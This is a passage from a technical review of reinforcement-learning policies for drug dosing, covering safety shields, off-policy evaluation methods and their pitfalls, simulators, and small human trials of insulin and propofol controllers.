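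Unplanned events can make the forecast completely wrong, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge for unannounced meals and acute stress. An unannounced meal makes glucose higher than the forecast, so the shield is likely to hold back insulin that the patient needs. Skipping a planned meal is more dangerous. If glucose is 120 and the meal would raise it by 100, taking 2 units of insulin beforehand would leave it at about 120. Without the meal, the same dose would take it toward 20.

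The shield can do little to improve a weak policy, because it mostly chooses among the doses that policy prefers. PCPO had failed even on its training patient, and with the shield its time in range in type 1 diabetes went from 34.6 to 34.9 percent. In patients without a pump, PCPO did better with the fixed rules than with the shield, because the fixed rules can override the policy entirely.

Forecasting also takes computing time. Simulations with the predictive shield took 33 to 41 times as long as those without it. A server can easily finish the forecasts within a five-minute interval, but an insulin pump has a much less powerful processor.

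### A limiter that looks 30 minutes ahead

Huang and colleagues used a shorter forecast in the safety limiter of their hybrid controller. The limiter simulates 30 sequences of doses over the next half hour and discards any that would take glucose too low. It then gives the first dose of the remaining sequence with the highest total reward. If no sequence is safe, it scales the policy's dose with almost the same formula that Zhao and colleagues used, but stops insulin below 54 mg/dL instead of 80. The paper gives the glucose limit for discarding a sequence as 54 mg/dL in one place and 70 in another.

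With the same steady four-hour action, only an eighth of an insulin dose has worked after half an hour. At a glucose of 150 mg/dL, a dose of 4 units would eventually cause a fall of 200 mg/dL, but after 30 minutes glucose would still be 125, so the dose would pass either threshold. Real insulin acts even less in the first half hour, which would make the check weaker still. The limiter can stop a patient who is already close to hypoglycemia from getting more insulin, but the learned policy has to protect against stacking.

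The limiter also stays off until the typical forecast error falls below 15 mg/dL, and the forecasting network has to learn from the patient's own data. The limiter therefore doesn't protect the patient during the earliest and most erratic part of training.

Adults spent slightly more time in range with this controller than with standard insulin therapy (72.5 versus 69.9 percent), even though the standard therapy had the advantage of meal information. They also spent more time below 70 mg/dL (1.52 versus 0.86 percent). Children did worse with the controller than with standard therapy, with or without the limiter. Huang and colleagues attribute this to children's faster and larger glucose changes, which the forecasts did not capture well.

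### Falling back when evidence is thin

A shield can also check how much evidence supports a dose and use a default when there is too little. In the program for elderly burn patients, the default was to make no recommendation.

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) is a well-known method of this kind for offline learning. It counts how often each dose appears in the records for a given state. The new policy keeps the clinicians' original probabilities for doses below a minimum count and moves all the remaining probability to the best of the other doses.

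In the earlier example of 100 insulin decisions at a glucose of 200 mg/dL, clinicians gave 0, 1 or 2 units in 95 cases, 3 units in four cases and 5 units once. With a minimum count of ten, SPIBB would give 2 units 95 percent of the time, 3 units 4 percent and 5 units 1 percent. The misleadingly high Q-value of 5 units has no effect, but because SPIBB copies the clinicians' behavior for rare doses, it still gives 5 units as often as they did, which could kill the patient.

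Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address this by adding a shield to SPIBB. Their method calculates a range for the probability of each possible result of a dose, instead of a single estimate. The range extends on either side of the estimate by

η = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of times the dose appears in that state and δ is the accepted chance that the range is wrong. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within these ranges. It allows a dose only if, with the safest possible treatment afterwards, the patient would still reach a target state without passing through an unsafe one with at least a chosen probability.

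This deals well with rare doses that have perfect records, such as the treatment that the AI Clinician recommended in the state that Ji and colleagues examined. For simplicity, treat survival as the immediate result and set δ to 0.001:

| Treatment | Recorded survival | η | Worst-case survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the AI Clinician | 6 of 6 (100%) | 80 points | 20% |
| Common practice | 148 of 161 (92%) | 15 points | 77% |

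The common treatment is now clearly the better choice. But if the shield required 90 percent survival, it would reject both treatments. The common treatment would need about 10,000 cases in this one state to pass, and the AI Clinician's training data had only 17,083 patients across all 750 states. A complete model needs an even smaller δ for each range, because the total chance of error is divided among all the ranges.

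On four benchmark problems, the shield usually prevented unsafe policies and improved both average and worst-case performance, especially with little data. To use the method, designers must know which states are unsafe and which changes of state are possible. The ranges account only for chance, so they do not correct for confounding.

Galesloot and colleagues also judge each decision without counting the risk from earlier decisions. A policy could choose a barely acceptable dose every time, and the risks would add up, as they do over 48 decisions with the predictive shield.

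*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to online learning. Its method uses sampled experience to build a model with ranges before the policy starts to learn. The paper proves that the shield blocks every policy that is unsafe under at least one model within those ranges and allows all others. With high confidence, this protects the patient during and after learning. As more data narrow the ranges, the shield becomes less restrictive and the policy can approach the best possible reward.

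### Should the policy train with the shield on?

A policy that learns in a real patient needs a shield starting with the first dose. If the policy learns in a simulator, designers can choose whether to use a shield during training, and both options have drawbacks.

If the shield is on during training, the program has to record each result under the dose actually given. Suppose the policy proposes 5 units, the shield reduces this to 1 unit, and glucose stays in range. If the program stores the result under the proposed dose, the critic learns that 5 units is a good choice. The policy may then propose 5 units regularly, leaving the shield to reduce the dose, which causes no harm until the shield fails or its forecast is wrong.

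Storing the result under the dose that the patient received avoids that false lesson. However, the program then has no data on 5 units, and the network may extrapolate its Q-values to untried higher doses. The program could store the 1-unit result and also add a penalty for proposing 5 units. A shield that supplies the list of safe doses in advance avoids the mismatch, because the policy can propose only what the patient will receive. Even then, the policy does not learn how to choose doses without the list.

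Huang and colleagues train their policy to imitate the doses the limiter selects. This should make the policy's own proposals safer over time, but it also teaches the policy to copy any dose that looked good for only 30 minutes. Their main tests compare the complete controller with plain PPO and with standard therapy, so it is unclear how the policy would dose with the limiter off.

Kwon and colleagues trained their policies without the shield and added it only for the tests. The policies therefore cannot have come to rely on it, and the gains show that a shield can help a policy that never trained with one. The disadvantage is that the policies did not learn to plan around the shield's corrections. The predictive shield intervened in 28 to 34 percent of decisions for the seven working algorithms, so the patient often did not get the treatment the policy had planned.

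A sensible compromise would be to train the policy with the shield on and then test it in a simulator with the shield off. If failures rise sharply, the policy relies on the shield. A device with such a policy should switch to a simple default, such as the preprogrammed background rate of insulin, whenever the shield loses its sensor data or cannot finish its forecast in time.

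## How dosing policies are tested, and what trials in patients have found

Researchers can test a finished policy on old records, in a simulator or in people. They usually start with records, which cost little and put nobody at risk. But the patients in those records received their clinicians' doses, so researchers must estimate how they would have done on the policy's doses. This is called off-policy evaluation, and its two main methods are importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation.

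### Importance sampling

Importance sampling relies on recorded patients who happened to receive the doses that the policy would have given. Each patient gets a weight, which is a product over all of that patient's decisions:

w = [ π(a₁ | s₁) / μ(a₁ | s₁) ] × [ π(a₂ | s₂) / μ(a₂ | s₂) ] × …

Here π is the chance that the policy would give the recorded dose, and μ is the chance that clinicians would. The policy's estimated value is

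V = ( w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + w_N·G_N ) / N

where G is a patient's return and N is the number of patients. If the policy always gives the same dose in the same state, anyone who received a different dose at any decision has a weight of zero.

Suppose 1,000 patients each had ten decisions, and at each one clinicians independently had a 50 percent chance of choosing the policy's dose:

| Decisions so far | Patients who still match | Weight of each |
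|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2 |
| 3 | 125 | 8 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 |

After ten decisions, the estimate depends on about one patient. If the return is 100 for survival and 0 for death, and that patient lived, the policy's estimated value is 1,024 × 100 / 1,000 = 102.4, which is above the maximum of 100. There is also a 38 percent chance that no patient matches, in which case the estimate is zero. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate between 0 and 100, but with one matching patient it equals that patient's outcome.

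A real policy's doses can match those of even fewer patients. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, trained a policy called GLUCOSE to choose insulin doses every hour on the first day after surgery. In their test records, clinicians had given exactly the recommended dose 27.3 percent of the time. At that rate, hardly any patients would match for the whole day. If the hours were independent, the chance of matching for all 24 would be 0.273²⁴, or about 3 in 100 trillion. The real chance is higher because a stable patient may need no insulin for hours.

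Researchers can measure how much data is left after weighting with the effective sample size:

n_eff = ( sum of the weights )² / ( sum of the squared weights )

If ten patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 90, the effective sample size is 100² / 8,110, or about 1.2 patients. Sun and Tang's most favorable estimate for a sepsis policy had this weakness, with an effective sample size of about 26 patients.

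The clinicians' probabilities, μ, are also estimates, and their errors multiply. If μ is 10 percent too low at each of ten decisions, the patient's weight is almost three times too large.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) trains a new network to predict the return of a policy that no longer changes. It works as follows:

1. Start with a Q-value of zero for every state and dose.
2. For each recorded decision, calculate a target: r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the dose the policy would give next.
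3. Train the network to predict these targets from the recorded states and doses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.
5. Average Q(s₀, π(s₀)) over the patients' first recorded states.

Unlike Q-learning, FQE does not select the dose with the highest estimated value, which removes one cause of overestimation. It also uses far more of the data, since all 10,000 decisions in the example above contribute to the estimate. Even if no patient received a high dose followed by a low one, FQE can evaluate that sequence by combining the start of one patient's record with the end of another's.

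That combination is valid only if the state contains everything that matters about both patients. The network also has to estimate the value of doses clinicians rarely gave from little data, and it can't correct records that binning has distorted.

Some studies skip FQE and report the Q-values that the policy learned during training. These are a poor substitute because the policy chooses doses with high Q-values, including values that are high by mistake. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, compared the two in about 450 training runs on stroke patients' records. The policy's own Q-values were 5 to 131 times as large as FQE's estimates.

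### A stroke policy whose advantage disappeared

Rhee's main analysis covers 44,894 patients treated at 20 South Korean hospitals. The policies chose among six treatments, mostly combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins, once in the acute phase and again at discharge. They selected drugs rather than doses, but the evaluation problems are the same.

Importance sampling was useless here, even with only two decisions. The effective sample size was 0.21 percent of the data, or about 94 patients if we apply that share to all patients. Clinicians rarely gave some treatments, and a patient who received a treatment with a 2.5 percent probability at both decisions could have a weight of 40 × 40 = 1,600.

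With FQE, the main policy at first seemed to beat the clinicians. Its reward came mostly from the modified Rankin scale, which measures disability from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee then trained a separate model to predict each patient's disability from information recorded before treatment, and based the reward on the difference:

adjusted reward = −( actual disability − predicted disability ) / 6

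The reward was now positive for a patient with a predicted score of 4 who ended at 3, and negative for a patient with a predicted score of 1 who ended at 2.

| Reward | Estimated gain over clinicians | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Three-month disability, adjusted | +0.0033 | 0.13 |
| Same, with adjusted penalty for early worsening | +0.0025 | 0.29 |
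| Disability at one year (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| One-year disability, adjusted | −0.0004 | 0.84 |

Rhee concludes that the original reward largely reflected how sick patients were on arrival, and that this was wrongly counted as a benefit of treatment in the evaluation. One reason to believe this is that the adjustment subtracts the same amount from a patient's reward whatever treatment the patient gets. It should therefore lower the policy's value and the clinicians' value equally, so accurate estimates of the policy's gain over the clinicians would not have changed.

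However, Rhee trained a new policy for each reward, so part of the change may come from differences between policies. The three-month comparison is also flawed because the original reward included a penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery, which the adjusted reward left out. The one-year comparison doesn't have that mismatch, and its gain disappeared completely. All the p-values are probably too small because they were calculated as if 15 overlapping analyses of the same patients were independent.

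The gains were also tiny from the start. One point on the disability scale corresponds to 0.167 in reward, so even the gain of 0.0101 is an average improvement of 0.06 points. With nearly 45,000 patients, a difference can be statistically significant even if it is too small for any patient to notice.

The E-value, a standard check for confounding, measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result. For the gain of 0.0101 it was 18.4, which is high and gave no warning of confounding, but most of that gain then vanished. The check missed the problem because it covers only unrecorded factors, and the patients' initial severity was recorded.

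Rhee recommends that researchers report fitted Q evaluation (FQE), check the effective sample size, adjust the reward for the patient's initial condition, and confirm any gain with a method other than reinforcement learning. The 2018 paper on the AI Clinician used weighted importance sampling for its evaluation and did not report FQE.

### What simulators can and cannot show

A simulator can give a virtual patient the doses a policy chooses and calculate their effects. It can also test two controllers on the same patient, repeat a rare emergency thousands of times, and continue a run long after a clinician would have stepped in.

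Failure in a simulator is a good reason not to try a policy on people, but success is weaker evidence because the simulator's equations may leave out whatever would make the policy fail in a real patient. Even the UVA/Padova simulator replaces animal tests but not human trials.

Testing a policy on the equations it was trained on, as Yan and colleagues did for sepsis, can make the results look even better. A fairer test changes the equations, adds disturbances that were absent from training, and uses new virtual patients, but its designers can still only include the kinds of variation they have thought of.

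### Fifty studies and three human trials

Few learned policies get any further than this. For *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare, published from 2016 to 2026:

| Most advanced test | Studies |
|---|---|
| Old records only | 45 |
| Simulator | 2 |
| Prospective trial in people | 3 |

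Only one of the three human trials tested drug dosing, using insulin for type 2 diabetes. The others tested brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and a digital treatment for incontinence after prostate surgery. In 43 of the 50 studies, researchers rearranged the data into regular time steps, which can make estimates from old records too optimistic.

The review covers only offline learning, so it leaves out policies that were trained in a simulator before being used to treat people, such as the one in the propofol trial described below.

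### A blinded review of insulin doses

Clinicians can also judge a policy's doses without giving them to patients. Desman and colleagues tested GLUCOSE this way after training it on data from 5,228 heart surgery patients. GLUCOSE learns the range of returns that could follow each dose instead of only the average.

The researchers had trained 200 models and kept the one with the best FQE result on 920 test patients. As with picking the best-looking dose, this favors options whose estimates are too high. If the 200 models were equally good and their estimates had independent errors, the chosen model's estimate would be about 2.7 standard deviations too high. The estimated gain over clinicians was 1.29 points on those test patients but 0.39 on 649 patients from other hospitals. Differences between the hospitals could also explain some of the drop.

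The human review used the records of 20 patients. Two endocrinologists chose an insulin dose for every hour, with the whole record in front of them, including the insulin each patient had received and the glucose levels that followed. GLUCOSE had only the information available at that hour. On average, its doses were closer to the endocrinologists' than those of the treating clinicians were:

| Patients | GLUCOSE, average difference | Treating clinicians, average difference |
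|---|---|---|
| 10 from the original hospital | 0.90 units | 1.97 units |
| 10 from other hospitals | 1.90 units | 2.24 units |

Six other clinicians then chose doses for the same patients, also with the full records. Senior intensive care doctors chose doses slightly closer to the endocrinologists' than GLUCOSE did, and junior doctors and nurse practitioners chose doses slightly further away, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Two other senior doctors rated all the dosing plans without knowing their source, and judged GLUCOSE's plans comparable to or better than the human plans for safety, effectiveness and acceptability.

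This is good evidence that specialists find the doses sensible, and the policy's caution helps explain why. In the cases at the original hospital where GLUCOSE and clinicians disagreed most, glucose averaged 142 mg/dL. Clinicians gave an average of 5.9 units of insulin in these cases, and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8.

It is much weaker evidence about rare errors. Twenty patients dosed hourly for 24 hours receive 480 doses. Even if reviewers had checked every dose and found none dangerous, that would be compatible with a rate of one dangerous dose in 160, or about one per patient per week.

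Desman and colleagues also report that patients spent the most time in the target range when their real doses matched the policy's. This adds little evidence that the policy's doses are better, because Gottesman and colleagues had found a similar pattern in sepsis for a policy that chose doses at random.

### Propofol in 15 volunteers

*Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia* (Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues, 2014) reports an early test in people of a learned policy that controlled a drug directly. Every five seconds, the policy chose one of 15 infusion rates to keep the bispectral index at a target. The reward was minus the distance from the target.

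The researchers used Q-learning to train the policy on one simulated patient, a 21-year-old man weighing 75 kg, whose response to propofol varied between episodes. Training took 50 million episodes, or about a week on a desktop computer, and produced a fixed table with one infusion rate for each state. The researchers then tested this table on 1,000 virtual patients who differed in age, size, sex and sensitivity to the drug, with random surgical disturbances and noise in the readings.

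The 15 volunteers were healthy and aged 18 to 26. They lay in an operating room with standard monitoring, and an anesthesiologist started the automatic control. The policy could choose at most 6 mL of propofol a minute. It held each volunteer at a target of 40 and a target of 60, usually for about half an hour each. Partway through each period, the researchers applied an electrical stimulus to the thigh to imitate surgery.

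The table compares medians. The volunteers' medians come from their individual results, and the virtual patients' medians combine results for targets of 40, 50 and 60.

| | Virtual patients | Volunteers, target 60 | Volunteers, target 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time within 5 points of target | 82.4% | 89.1% | 67.2% |
| Root-mean-square error (index points) | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.4 |

The simulator predicted performance fairly well at the lighter level of sedation but overestimated it at the deeper one. Moore and colleagues aimed to keep volunteers within 5 points of the target for 80 percent of the time. Ten of the 15 volunteers met that goal at a target of 60, but only two did at 40. The researchers describe the shortfall at 40 as narrow, but volunteers were within range for an average of 64 percent of the time.

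Some problems appeared only with real people and equipment. In pilot tests on volunteers, noisy readings and delays made the control oscillate, and the researchers had to change how the policy received its measurements. During the study itself, one volunteer with a cold coughed repeatedly and stayed within 5 points of the target only 28 percent of the time at the deeper level. Another session ended early because someone had set up the pump incorrectly after changing the syringe.

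The trial shows that a policy trained entirely in a simulator can control sedation in healthy young adults under close supervision. It had no control group, and its results were compared only with published results for other controllers. It also involved no surgery and no elderly or sick patients, who are more likely to have dangerous drops in blood pressure.

### RL-DITR in 16 inpatients

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported the insulin trial covered in Frost and colleagues' review in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. They trained their system, RL-DITR, on the records of 12,981 patients in Shanghai. One network learned to predict how a patient's glucose would respond to insulin. They then trained the dosing policy on this model, with a second training term that kept its doses close to those of clinicians.

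The model's glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.1 mmol/L (38 mg/dL) in new patients from the same hospitals. This is a large error for someone whose glucose is close to 70 mg/dL, so favoring doses close to clinicians' doses probably mattered a great deal.

The researchers introduced the system in stages. They compared its doses with those of physicians on old cases, then let endocrinologists review its recommendations at the bedside, and only then ran a trial. The 16 trial patients were in the hospital to get their glucose under control. Their safeguards were extensive:

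- A physician chose the starting insulin regimen.
- The physician in charge confirmed the system's doses twice a day and could reject any of them.
- Staff measured glucose by finger prick seven times a day.
- Patients ate standard meals at regular times and had no scheduled exercise.
- The trial excluded people who were pregnant, due for surgery, or had severe complications such as ketoacidosis.

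Treatment lasted five days:

| | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose from finger pricks | 200 mg/dL | 155 mg/dL |
| Time in range | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 250 mg/dL | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Glucose improved greatly, and patients spent no more time below 70 mg/dL. But the trial had no control group, and patients like these usually improve in the hospital because their meals are regular and physicians adjust their insulin. When Wang and colleagues chose the trial's size, they assumed from earlier patients that clinicians' adjustments would lower mean glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, from a starting point of 11. In the trial it fell by the same amount, from 11.1. This suggests that the system can do this routine work under supervision, but not that it outperforms a physician.

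### What 16 patients can rule out

None of the 16 patients had severe hypoglycemia, which the trial defined as glucose below 2.2 mmol/L (40 mg/dL) or an episode that required another person's help. If the true share of patients who would have such an episode is p, the chance of seeing none among 16 is (1 − p)¹⁶:

| True share of patients with an episode | Chance of none among 16 |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92% |
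| 5% | 44% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 17% | 5% |

With 95 percent confidence, the trial rules out only rates of severe hypoglycemia above about 17 percent, or one patient in six. A system that caused it in one patient out of 20 would still have had nearly an even chance of causing no cases in the trial.

Counting days instead of patients doesn't help much. Sixteen patients over five days make 80 patient-days. If none of those days has an episode, and the days are independent, the trial rules out episodes on more than about 3.7 percent of days. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent of patients would take about 300 patients with no episodes.

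All these limits apply to the policy together with its safeguards. Physicians adopted 90.2 percent of the recommendations. If even one of the doses they rejected would have caused severe hypoglycemia, the policy on its own would have had a worse record. The trial therefore can't support using the same policy at home, where meals vary and nobody confirms the doses.

### A learned mealtime module at the University of Virginia

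The University of Virginia is testing a more limited role for reinforcement learning. Its automated insulin system, AIDANET, uses a phone app to control a commercial pump based on readings from a glucose sensor. The researchers kept the conventional controller and added a module trained by reinforcement learning, the Bolus Priming System, which is meant to improve glucose control at meals without the user having to announce them.

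According to the university's announcement, UVA (2025), computer simulations helped to win FDA approval for the trial. It was designed for 16 adults with type 1 diabetes and had three stages:

1. Participants use the standard system at home for a week.
2. They stay at a supervised site and use the standard and new versions for 18 hours each. Half start with the standard version and half with the new one.
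3. They use the new version at home for a week, with remote monitoring.

CenterWatch's registry listing for *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* describes further safeguards. Participants had to live with, or within about 30 minutes of, someone who knew what to do in severe hypoglycemia. The trial excluded anyone who had lost consciousness or had a seizure from low glucose in the past year.

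The supervised stage is the strongest part of the design because each person serves as their own control and the order of the versions varies. But with 16 people using each version for 18 hours, it provides only 12 patient-days per version, which is enough to reveal a gross fault or a large difference after meals but not a rare overdose.

The listing gave July 31, 2025 as the expected completion date, but no results appear to have been published by early December 2026. The university has begun recruiting adults for a longer study of about nine weeks, mostly at home, according to UVA Health's *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming*. Power's *AI Bolus Priming for Type 1 Diabetes*, a page on a trial-listing site, describes the study's module as artificial intelligence that learns meal patterns. Neither page mentions reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether this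 study tests the same module.

### Neural networks that imitate MPC

Other trials have let a neural network control insulin, but these networks learned to copy a conventional controller instead of maximizing a reward. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe a pilot crossover trial that compared one with the MPC it imitates:

| | Neural network | MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 86.1% | 87.5% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.9% | 1.8% |

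The network needed only a sixth of the computation, which is useful in a small device. The similar glucose levels are a sign of success, because the network was meant to copy its model.

In a separate trial, Pryor and colleagues replaced AIDANET's model predictive controller with a neural network that needed 11 kilobytes of storage instead of about 3,500. Six adults used the network for one week and their usual commercial system for another. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that 99 percent of the network's small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original controller's, and that the two never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. With no meal announcements, participants' glucose was in range 67.7 percent of the time.

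Developers of an imitating network can compare each of its doses with the dose it should have copied, at any number of simulated states, before anybody uses it. The risk from the remaining 1 percent of doses, about three a day at one dose every five minutes, depends on how large the differences are. A policy meant to improve on existing treatment has no such reference, so a dose that differs from the MPC's may be an improvement or a mistake. These trials are therefore evidence that a neural network can safely run a pump for a short time, but not that a policy trained on a reward will find safe doses.

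### The clinician as the last check

Many proposed systems only recommend doses and rely on a clinician to reject bad ones. This works only when decisions are infrequent. A physician can review RL-DITR's doses twice a day, and perhaps GLUCOSE's every hour. An insulin pump that acts every five minutes decides far too often for such review, and the propofol policy made 720 decisions an hour. In those cases a clinician can watch the patient and stop the pump, but only an automatic shield can check each dose.

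When a clinician can review recommended doses, the value of the review depends on what share of the dangerous ones the clinician catches. Suppose one recommendation in 500 is dangerous. If the clinician catches 90 percent of these, one recommendation in 5,000 is dangerous and gets through. If the clinician comes to trust the system more and catches only 50 percent, the figure rises to one in 1,000, five times as many, even though the policy is the same.

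In the study by Wang and colleagues, endocrinologists repeated their bedside review after at least two weeks of working with the system and adopted 77.5 percent of its regimens, clearly more than in the initial review. The researchers take this as a sign that the system was gradually being accepted into routine care, but it could equally mean that the physicians had become less critical. An adoption rate cannot distinguish the two, because a physician who rejects one recommendation in ten at random has the same rate as one who rejects only the dangerous tenth.

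A direct test would mix deliberately unsafe recommendations with good ones in a simulated ward and count how many of the unsafe ones clinicians stop. There is some reason for concern that they might follow unsafe advice, because in the earlier experiment AI advice swayed critical care physicians without significantly improving their decisions.

It also matters who reviews a system's doses, because the doctors with the most to gain from its advice are likely to be the least able to recognize when it is wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that their system could be especially helpful to junior physicians and doctors who are not diabetes specialists. In their comparison on past cases, junior physicians' doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.46 units, compared with 1.18 for the system and 0.95 for senior physicians.
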